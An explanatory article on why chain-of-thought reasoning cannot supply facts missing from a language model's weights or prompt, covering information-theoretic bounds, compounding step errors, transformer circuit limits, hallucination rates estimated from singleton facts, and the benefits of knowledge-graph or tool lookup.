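# Chain-of-thought reasoning beyond a language model's own knowledge, and how knowledge graphs can ground it

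## What a chain of thought can draw on

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Since 2022, researchers have had these models write out intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, before answering a question. The technique works very well on school arithmetic, where the question contains everything the answer depends on. Many other questions, such as whether a certain drug acts on a certain protein or when a certain football coach has his birthday, depend on a fact that the question leaves out and the model may not have learned in training. One place to get such a fact is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named things with labelled links between them. Researchers study both how far written reasoning gets on its own and how to connect a graph to a model when that is not far enough.

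### How a model writes a chain

A model's output depends on its weights, its prompt and chance. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The information about the world stored in them is called the model's parametric knowledge. The prompt is the question plus any instructions, examples or documents that come with it.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes text generation as a loop. Software cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. The layers of the network update these lists in the light of the surrounding text, and the last layer gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. One such run is a forward pass. A decoding rule then picks a token, often with some randomness, the software adds it to the end of the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text. Majumdar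 (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole reply y₁ … y_L to a prompt X as a product with one factor per pass:

Q(y₁, …, y_L | X) = Q(y₁ | X) × Q(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × Q(y_L | y₁, …, y_L₋₁, X)

The chain of thought is the first part of this output. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) splits generation into two steps. The model samples a chain c given the question x, then samples an answer given both x and c. The chain helps because later passes take it as input. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is part of the text, the model can use the 3 without working it out again.

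### What prompting and reinforcement learning change

That subtraction comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a chain and an answer. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, a model whose prompt showed only answers gave 27. With worked examples in the prompt, it went through the steps and gave 9. In two control experiments, the model either wrote a row of dots in place of the steps or wrote the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary prompting, so the gain seems to have come from writing the steps in words before the answer.

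Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and added only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. One model's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday background knowledge.

By late 2026 the strongest models reason whether or not they are asked to, which makes the benefit of chain of thought hard to measure. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that still has the switch, wrote long replies to 79% of competition mathematics questions even when the researchers asked for only the answer, so its measured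 gain from chain of thought was just 2.7 points. When they began the answer for it and cut it off 16 tokens later, the gain was 16.0 points.

Reinforcement learning, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights. Ma and Hewitt train a model on trivia questions with a reward of 1 point for an exact match, half a point for a reply that contains the right answer, and 0 otherwise, minus a small deduction for bad formatting. They don't grade the chain of thought. Their algorithm follows GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several replies to each question, eight here, and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of above-average replies more likely and those of below-average replies less likely.

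The reward brings in outside information because it is computed using the answer key. But it covers only the training questions, and it only works when some reply in the group scores better than the rest. If the model guesses blindly at a birthday in eight replies, one of them will be right only about 2% of the time. *GIVE* (He, Ma et al., 2024) makes the general point that prompting and reinforcement learning both assume the model's parametric memory is good enough to reason from. That assumption is reasonable for mathematics, but the paper argues that it fails for scientific questions whose facts are rare on the web.

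### A small knowledge graph

A knowledge graph keeps its facts as triplets. Each triplet has the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), where the entities are nodes in the graph and the relation is the label on the link between them. Here is a graph of five triplets about invented people:

```
Mara Lind --------coach-------> Tomas Reye ---birthday---> 9 October
    |                               |
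   club                         birthplace
    |                               |
    v                               v
Northport Rovers --home town-->   Aldby
```

The top left link is the triplet (Mara Lind, coach, Tomas Reye). A program needs only that triplet to answer "Who is Mara Lind's coach?" But "When is the birthday of Mara Lind's coach?" is a two-hop question, because the program has to follow the coach link to Reye and then the birthday link to the date. Before following any links, it has to match the name in the question to the right node, a step called entity linking.

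Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching outside text or triplets and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. *DAGR* (Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar, 2025) adapts this to graphs. To find when the team that Michael's best friend supports last won the championship, a model first writes three simpler questions: who the friend is, which team he supports, and when that team last won. The system fetches a piece of the graph for each question, using the previous answer to guide the next search, and merges the pieces into the final prompt. The method depends on the quality of the graph. For example, if nobody had entered Reye's birthday, the path above would stop at Reye.

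### Why longer reasoning cannot supply a missing fact

A language model generates the chain C from only its weights W, the prompt X and random numbers R, which are used to choose the token at each step. The random numbers are independent of the fact F.

The mutual information I(A; B) measures, in bits, how much learning B reduces one's uncertainty about A. The conditional form I(A; B | D) measures how much B still helps someone who already has D. For a chain of thought,

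I(F; C | W, X) ≤ I(F; R | W, X) = 0

The inequality holds because, once W and X are fixed, the chain depends only on the random numbers R, and no calculation on R can give more information about F than R contains (the data processing inequality). So the chain adds no information about the fact beyond what the weights and the prompt already contain.

This equation is true of every fact, including facts that the model has thoroughly learned. On its own, then, it does not mark off the hopeless cases. For that one needs the total:

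I(F; W, X, C) = I(F; W, X) + I(F; C | W, X) = I(F; W, X)

A chain of thought, however long, adds no information to what the model's weights and the prompt already contain.

The closest published form of the argument concerns pupils' mistakes in algebra. A pupil who answers −4 to (−2)² may have squared the 2 and then put the minus sign in front, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. In *Probe Before You Preach*, Xu and Yu (2026) prove that a chain computed from the problem and the pupil's answer has zero mutual information with the pupil's actual misconception, conditional on that problem and answer. They assume that the model has no other information about the pupil, and note that any new evidence, such as a follow-up answer, must be added to what is conditioned on. Likewise, when a model searches in the middle of its reasoning, each result joins the prompt, and the equation then applies to the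 longer prompt.

A model asked for Tomas Reye's birthday without a knowledge graph can only guess. Reye is invented, so no training text mentions him, and the question gives no hint. Ignoring leap years and the mild seasonality of births, each date has probability 1/365. Xu and Yu also show that any guesser, randomized or not, errs with probability at least one minus the probability of the most likely option, so the model is right at most 1 time in 365, or 0.27%. The uncertainty stays at 8.5 bits however long the model reasons about name days or the months in which footballers tend to be born.

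If the prompt contains the triplet (Tomas Reye, birthday, 9 October), the uncertainty drops to zero because the model only has to copy the date. A document that said only that the birthday is in October would leave 31 possible dates, or about 5 bits of uncertainty.

Majumdar expresses this as a ceiling on reliability, equal to the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input resolves. The ceiling is 0 for the bare question about Reye and 1 once the triplet is added. He proves that a larger model or more data cannot raise the ceiling, that extra context never lowers it, and that context raises it by the share of uncertainty it removes. He lists factual question answering among the tasks where retrieval can in principle raise the ceiling to 1. However, his formula includes only the prompt. For factual questions it should also include the model's weights, since a model can recall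 a well-known birthday without retrieval.

Real models do guess in this situation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues expect errors even on birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text.

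### How guessing can pass for knowledge

Many studies of what a model knows use a measure named pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A high k gives the model many chances to bring out a fact that it holds but rarely produces. It also gives it many chances to be lucky. For k independent guesses among 365 dates,

pass@k = 1 − (364/365)^k

and for k = 100 this comes to about 24%. A guesser that never repeated a date would reach 100/365, or 27%. So a model with no knowledge at all of anybody's birthday could score 24% at pass@100 on a birthday quiz, against 0.27% at pass@1, and the steep rise would look a lot like hidden knowledge coming out. With four-option multiple choice the effect is far worse: ten random picks include the right option 94% of the time.

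An evaluation can account for lucky guesses by using questions with very many possible answers or by subtracting the score that guessing would achieve. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which sampled up to 100 answers per question, kept only relations with a large answer space in one of its two question sets. Even when guessing hasn't inflated it, pass@100 is of limited use to someone who wants the answer, because picking the right one out of a hundred samples requires an answer key or some other check.

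### What the argument leaves open

The equations describe a reader with unlimited computing power, who would extract everything the weights imply, but a real model does not.

Suppose a model's weights hold, from separate documents, that Lind's coach is Reye and that Reye's birthday is 9 October. The weights then contain the birthday of Lind's coach, even if no document put the two facts together. A chain that names Reye and then the date adds no bits in the sense above, but it may be the only way the model gets to the answer. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a chain as meaningful only if at least one step makes relevant knowledge accessible within the available computing budget. A meaningful chain therefore always contributes something by this definition, even when the equation gives zero, because the equation assumes unlimited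 computing and the definition assumes a fixed budget.

This kind of deduction fails if any step is missing. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) proves that if a chain reaches a necessary step that the model cannot identify from its training data, the later steps add no information about the correct answer. The proof assumes that a model cannot carry out such a step, so the result depends on that assumption, but it fits the two-hop case well. A model that gets from Lind to Reye but doesn't know Reye's birthday can keep writing fluently without getting closer to the answer.

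Birthdays are an extreme case because they follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help predict the next. Whether a drug treats a disease is easier to predict, because similar drugs often do similar things. The weights or the prompt may therefore contain partial information about a fact that nobody has written down, and the best guess can be much better than chance.

### Three ways to fall short

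A model that gets a factual question wrong may have suffered from any of three shortfalls, and they call for different remedies.

A computation shortfall occurs when the model has every fact it needs but the answer takes more successive steps than one forward pass can perform. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) models a pass as a circuit whose depth depends on the number of layers. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so the remaining steps require a chain, or a longer one. Some problems cannot be solved in a single forward pass, whatever the model's size. He et al. treat this as evidence that models need external knowledge, but by itself it is a reason to write a chain, which consists of many passes. Their argument about rare scientific facts is stronger.

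A recall shortfall occurs when a model's weights hold a fact but its direct answer misses it. More thinking can help in this case. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking helped models optimized for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded, but only 5–15% of those they had not.

The remaining possibility is a missing fact, which neither the weights nor the prompt supply or imply. Only an outside source helps with that.

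Two tests help tell these three causes apart. If the model still fails with the relevant triplets in its prompt, the problem is probably computation. If it succeeds with them, the cause was either recall or a missing fact, and the next test is to remove the triplets and sample many long chains of thought. A success rate well above guessing means that the weights held the fact or enough to deduce it. A hundred wrong answers make a missing fact likely but do not prove it, since Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had encoded a fact and still did not produce it after large-scale repeated sampling.

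## Multiplication and logic puzzles that defeat a single pass

On their conference slides, He and colleagues cite *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) for their claim that some problems cannot be solved in a single forward pass, whatever the model's size. The claim is true in a sense, but other papers prove it. Dziri and colleagues measured how often models failed at three tasks and proved results about errors building up over many steps.

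### Three tasks drawn as graphs

All three tasks need many small operations in the right order and no outside facts. The first is multiplying two numbers of up to five digits each. The second is the logic grid puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in which house, with which pet and which car. In the third, the model has to pick the numbers with the highest total from a list of integers without picking two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. A short program can find it with dynamic programming, which works out the best total for each tail of the list from the totals for shorter tails.

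Dziri and colleagues draw each solution as a computation graph. Unlike a knowledge graph, it holds the values that an algorithm produces as it runs, with links from each value to whatever the algorithm computes from it. Long multiplication of 7 × 49 looks like this:

```
7 × 9 = 63 ---+--- write 3 ----------------+
              |                            |
              +--- carry 6 ---+            +--- 343
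                              |            |
7 × 4 = 28 -------------------+--- 34 -----+
```

The longest path has four operations (multiply, carry, add, join), and the length of that path is the graph's reasoning depth. Larger problems have deeper and wider graphs, and accuracy fell quickly as they grew. The tests ran from January to May 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) gives these scores for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model:

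| Task | Size | GPT-4 accuracy, early 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication | 3 digits × 3 digits | 59% |
| Multiplication | 4 digits × 4 digits | 4% |
| Logic puzzle | 2 houses, 2 attributes | 100% |
| Logic puzzle | 4 houses, 4 attributes | 10% |
| Logic puzzle | 5 houses, 5 attributes | 0% |

These numbers are out of date. By October 2024, according to the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, struggled only beyond nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled at four. The older numbers also don't isolate a single pass, because an eight-digit product usually takes several tokens and some of the experiments had the models write out their steps.

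Further training on multiplication helped GPT-3 only a little. After Dziri and colleagues trained it on 1.8 million multiplication questions, it was nearly perfect on new questions of the sizes it had practised. On four-digit by three-digit products, which it had not practised, its accuracy was 2%, according to Quanta Magazine. The pattern was the same when they trained it on worked solutions, and when they trained it for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, in the hope that it would eventually learn a general method.

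The model did not always reach correct answers by a correct method. When it correctly multiplied a four-digit by a two-digit number, 82.3% of its solutions contained at least one wrong step. Shortcuts can produce some of the digits, since the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit is easy to estimate. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models were matching pieces of problems seen in training. That is a fair reading of the GPT-3 results, though they note that their budget kept them from training longer or on more data.

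### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, makes independent errors and never corrects them, its probability of finishing n steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and under 1% for 500. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the probability is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Dziri and colleagues prove a more careful version for an algorithm that applies one operation again and again. Let ε be the chance of an error at a step, and let c be the most likely it can be that a step taken from a wrong value lands back on the right one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps satisfies

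sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁)

and this bound tends towards c / (c + ε) as n grows. With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, the limit is 9%.

The result depends heavily on the size of c, which Dziri and colleagues argue is tiny because a wrong intermediate value rarely leads to the right one by luck. That is reasonable for a model that writes each step once without revising it. A model that rereads and corrects its work has a larger c, and with c = 5% the same formula gives a limit of 83%. So the theorem doesn't imply that long reasoning fails in general. Dziri and colleagues also point out that it applies to any good but imperfect estimator, not only to language models. It describes long sequences of steps, so it can't show that a single pass falls short.

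### What one pass can compute

That result comes from circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits needed to solve them. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so one pass corresponds to a wide circuit of fixed depth. The relevant class of problems is TC⁰, which contains those that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length.

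Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, prove that evaluating an arithmetic expression lies outside what one pass can do. For any fixed depth, and any width that grows only polynomially, some expressions are too long. The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of somewhat deeper circuits, as complexity theorists widely believe. Yet a transformer with only five layers and a fixed width can solve the same expressions if it writes out the steps:

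(2 + 3) × 4 − 6 → 5 × 4 − 6 → 20 − 6 → 14

Each line needs only a little work, and the depth of the whole computation grows with the length of the chain. (To keep the vocabulary finite, Feng and colleagues do the arithmetic modulo a prime number.)

Every model has expressions too long for it to evaluate in one pass, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that for any fixed length, a large enough model exists. Binghui Peng, who proved related limits, told Quanta Magazine that larger models solve harder problems but that the difficulty returns when the problems grow too.

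The length of the chain also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it takes on an input of n tokens. A number of steps proportional to log n adds very little. With about n steps, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. With about n² steps, it can decide whether a path of directed links joins two nodes in a graph, a task close to answering a multi-hop question from a knowledge graph. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These results assume an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens.

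Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use a more realistic model that rounds its numbers as real hardware does. One pass is then even weaker, because it cannot take a majority vote over a long input, while T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but without those steps they needed great depth or failed. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that a single artificial neuron, run in a loop for polynomially many steps, can compute everything that polynomial-size circuits can, so most of the theoretical power seems to come from the loop.

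Older experiments fit the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 test in which a model with 6 billion weights fell from 20.6% to 5.2% accuracy on grade-school word problems when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps. In another early test, the pass rate of the coding model Codex fell by a factor of two to three with each additional operation chained into a task.

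The theory is about what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. Haotian Ye, who worked on the proofs with Feng, cautioned in Quanta Magazine that whether a real model learns to do those computations depends on its training.

### Why multiplication is an odd example

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that integer multiplication is in TC⁰, so the bound on a single pass does not rule it out. Dziri and colleagues also say that all of their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express.

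In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. Trained only on questions and answers, it got less than 1% right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. They then added worked steps to the training examples and removed a few more of the steps in each round, until only the question and answer remained. The two-layer model trained this way got 100% right without writing any steps at test time.

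The researchers found that the successful model computed products of digit pairs at earlier positions and retrieved them when needed. The model with ordinary training learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the middle ones. Bai and colleagues then added a training signal that made the network track the running sum. According to the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, this raised the failing two-layer model to 99% accuracy. A network of this size therefore had room for the method, but ordinary training never found it. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) presents a 321-parameter network that multiplies numbers of any length when the digits are arranged to suit the computation.

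### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

By 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested several of these models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

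On easy puzzles, models without extra reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, and near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains, although they were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size.

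*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied within days. Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long move lists run into output limits and that models cut them short. When asked for a program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models did very well, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

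Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point about River Crossing and dropped the larger cases. The models had already mostly failed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of ten per move, against a limit of 64,000. The models typically made their first mistake around move 40. To test whether random sampling was to blame, they also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, and it still collapsed.

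*BeyondBench* (2025) describes such a mistake by Qwen3-4B, a small model solving a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without extended reasoning. After 22 correct moves, the model put disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3. It then continued with illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63 of 127.

Compounding error explains part of this. To write out all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly nine times in ten, a model can make only about one error per 10,000 moves. But if the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come after about the same number of moves however many disks there were, and one model made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity from training matters too, since larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web.

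The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues exclude code because they want to test whether the model can work through the steps itself. For Lawsen, a correct program shows that the model understands the puzzle. Both can be right about the facts, since the models had the method but couldn't carry it out reliably over hundreds of steps.

### Steps, tools and missing facts

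Ariel and colleagues found that several of the best models of 2026 always reason before answering, so the single-pass test is hard to repeat on them. Bai and colleagues say that commercial models that now multiply correctly may be calling a tool.

These tasks are easy for a model with a code tool. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, but a short recursive program prints them all without error, so the model only has to get the program right. Without tools, how far a model gets depends on how reliable each step is and how well it catches its own errors, and that limit has risen as models have improved.

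These failures show little about missing knowledge. Dziri and colleagues found that models usually got single steps right and went wrong when combining them. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, the prompt included the rules, and supplying the algorithm as well made no difference, which suggests that the models fell short in computation. Shojaee and colleagues say that their puzzles may not represent problems that depend on knowledge. A Python interpreter can multiply two fifty-digit numbers but can't work out Tomas Reye's birthday, so the case for giving a model a knowledge graph has to rest on facts of that kind.

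## Birthdays and other facts no pattern predicts

A model can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no training document compares those two numbers, because it can learn the rule, but no rule predicts Tomas Reye's birthday. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like the comparison systematic and facts like the birthday arbitrary. An arbitrary fact that is missing from the training text can't be inferred from the rest of it. Another of their examples is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, on which day and why. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model writes whole sentences like this on its own, nearly all of them will be false.

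Kalai and Vempala proved that a model trained only to predict text gets facts like birthdays wrong at a rate that one can estimate by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

### Counting what appears once

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. The singleton rate is 200 / 1,000, or 20%. The denominator is the number of statements, not people, so if the text gave the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements and the rate would be under 5%.

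The singleton rate estimates how much the text has missed. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, the chance that the other 999 never mention that person's birthday is 200 in 1,000. So if the text is a random sample of everything people write about birthdays, the next statement will be about a new person roughly 20% of the time. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, and the idea comes from Alan Turing.

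A model with a perfect memory would get all 200 singletons right, and the bound would still apply, because the errors in the bound are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the text.

### From missing people to wrong answers

If the model is asked for the birthdays of 1,000 people, sampled in the same way as the training text, it will have seen about 800 of them. Assume it remembers all 800. For the other 200, the best forecast gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. If the model answers by sampling from that forecast, it will get an average of 0.55 of those 200 birthdays right, so its expected error rate across all 1,000 people is 19.9%.

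Kalai and colleagues prove the general case by turning the model into a true-or-false classifier. They take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and label a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates per person. For any model,

error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (valid replies per question) / (wrong replies per question) − δ

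In the example, each date for an unfamiliar person has probability 1/365, just under the threshold, so the classifier labels all 200 true birthdays false. It is wrong on 20% of the true statements and none of the false ones, so its overall error rate is 10%, which doubles to 20%. Each question has two valid replies, the date and "I don't know", so the next term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. Subtracting it leaves a bound of 19.5%, close to the actual 19.9%.

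The term δ measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. δ is the difference between two shares: the share of the model's own output made up of replies to which it gives a probability above 1/364, and the share of real text made up of those same replies. In the example both shares are 80%, so δ is zero.

Ordinary pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave those replies a 90% share when their true share was 80%, scaling their probabilities down would improve its predictions, so further training would lower them. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the training loss with respect to this scaling, and the slope is zero at a minimum. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was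 well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### What the theorem assumes

For birthdays, their theorem about arbitrary facts says that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. The N term is large for small samples. At N = 1,000 it is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the worked example, although the direct calculation above still gives the rate to expect. With the same 20% singleton rate and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

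The proof assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. This is nearly true of birthdays. Kalai and Vempala point out that it is less true of lunches, because some people eat the same thing every day and a model that learns their habits will make fewer errors. The theorem also assumes that the training text has no mistakes, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these three conditions fail.

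Wrong answers also have to outnumber right ones by a wide margin, and the earlier version of the bound by Kalai and Vempala requires a much wider one. At 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 82%. The earlier bound is therefore not useful for birthdays. It suits facts with an enormous number of false variants, such as who ate what and where.

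The earlier proof also assumes that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and equally likely to come up. *Innovation* (2026) drops the second assumption. The error term then grows with the number of training documents, and the bound becomes trivial for a large enough corpus.

The last assumption is calibration, and developers can choose to break it.

### Saying "I don't know"

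The theorem allows a model to avoid every error in the example by replying "I don't know" to the 200 unfamiliar names. Replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/364 would then make up all of its output but only 80% of the real text, so δ would be 20% and the bound would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, those with no training after pretraining. A system that combined a question-and-answer database with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never make up a fact.

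Finished products still guess, and Kalai and colleagues mostly blame the tests. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting ignorance.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. With a probability p of being right, the expected score is

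p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs one point and the blind birthday guess is worth −0.99. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points.

How models rank on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a collection of results for models without browsing, lists OpenAI's o4-mini at 24% right and 75% wrong, and GPT-5-thinking-mini at 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

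The research organisation Epoch AI instead tells models to guess. Its *SimpleQA Verified* test has 1,000 questions, 22% of which have a date as the answer. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so accuracy depended heavily on how often a model guessed. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction describing the test as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. The change is sensible for measuring what a model remembers, but the resulting score can't show whether the model would decline to answer when it doesn't know.

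### How much fits in the weights

The singleton argument doesn't explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala expect research papers to appear several times in a training corpus, because authors list them on their own pages and indexes copy them, so there is no statistical need for a model to make up references, but models still do. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause of errors on references, since the weights must hold a great deal besides titles.

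A model's size limits how many birthdays it can store. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits. If a model has P parameters (the numbers in its weights) of b bits each, its weights have 2^(bP) possible settings. Each different list of birthdays needs its own setting, so the model can store at most bP / 8.5 birthdays.

A real model will have fewer than b bits available for facts. Assuming one bit per parameter for illustration, a model with a billion parameters would have room for about 117 million birthdays and nothing else. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, would have room for about 330 billion, some forty times the number of people alive. Lack of space could therefore limit a small model, but a very large model that misses a particular birthday has more probably never read it, or read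 it too rarely to learn it.

### Memorising compared with looking up

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) compare models that memorise facts with models that learn to query a database. Each fact has a name, an attribute and a value, like a triplet in a knowledge graph (for example, Kim Perial, birthplace, United Kingdom). They count a kind of model as able to solve the task if, for every possible set of facts, some setting of its weights recalls them all.

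They prove two theorems, which Odonnat (2026) states informally in slides for a talk of the same title:

- A model that relies on its weights alone needs a number of parameters that grows at least in proportion to the number of facts.
- With the right retrieval tool, there is a transformer that recalls everything, and its size doesn't depend on how many people the database covers.

The second result is possible because the model only has to learn a routine, which stays the same however many people there are. The model copies the attribute and the name from the question into a query, such as "find birthplace for Kim Perial", and then copies what the query returns into its answer.

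To test this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on sets of about ten to 100,000 invented facts and looked for the smallest model that reached 95% recall. The required size grew linearly with the number of facts for models without a tool, but stopped growing after a certain point for models with one.

Models trained with the tool on few facts memorised those facts and did badly when the researchers connected the models to a new database. Once the training set was large enough, the models learned to write correct queries, and their recall on new databases rose. So a model seems to learn to look things up only when it has too much to memorise.

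Houliston and colleagues also varied how strongly the facts depended on one another. The stronger the dependence, the smaller the model needed to memorise them, which fits the idea that arbitrary facts take more parameters to store. When they fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, they report that teaching the models to use a tool worked better than training the facts into them.

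The theorem assumes that the lookup tool works. In a real knowledge graph, the fact can be missing, or entity linking can fail. The theorem shows that lookup scales, but not how well a given lookup system works.

### Facts no training run could hold

Kalai and Vempala prove their result for a world that never changes, and note that real text goes out of date. A model's training data ends on some date. Some later facts follow from earlier ones, such as how old a known person will be next year, but the score of a match played the day after the cutoff doesn't, and no amount of capacity helps a model predict it reliably. Retraining moves the cutoff forward, but always leaves a new gap between the end of the data and the moment somebody asks.

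Private records, such as a clinic's appointment book or a firm's list of suppliers, may be years old and accurate, but they aren't in any text that a developer collects. Web search can't find them either, so the model needs a connection to the clinic's or the firm's own database. Unpublished laboratory results are also missing from that text, but a model can sometimes make an educated guess at them from similar published ones.

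The singleton rate is irrelevant to all these facts, or at least too optimistic. It estimates how often a question drawn from the same source as the training text will concern something new. Questions about yesterday or a private file come from a different source.

### Scores in 2026, and what search adds

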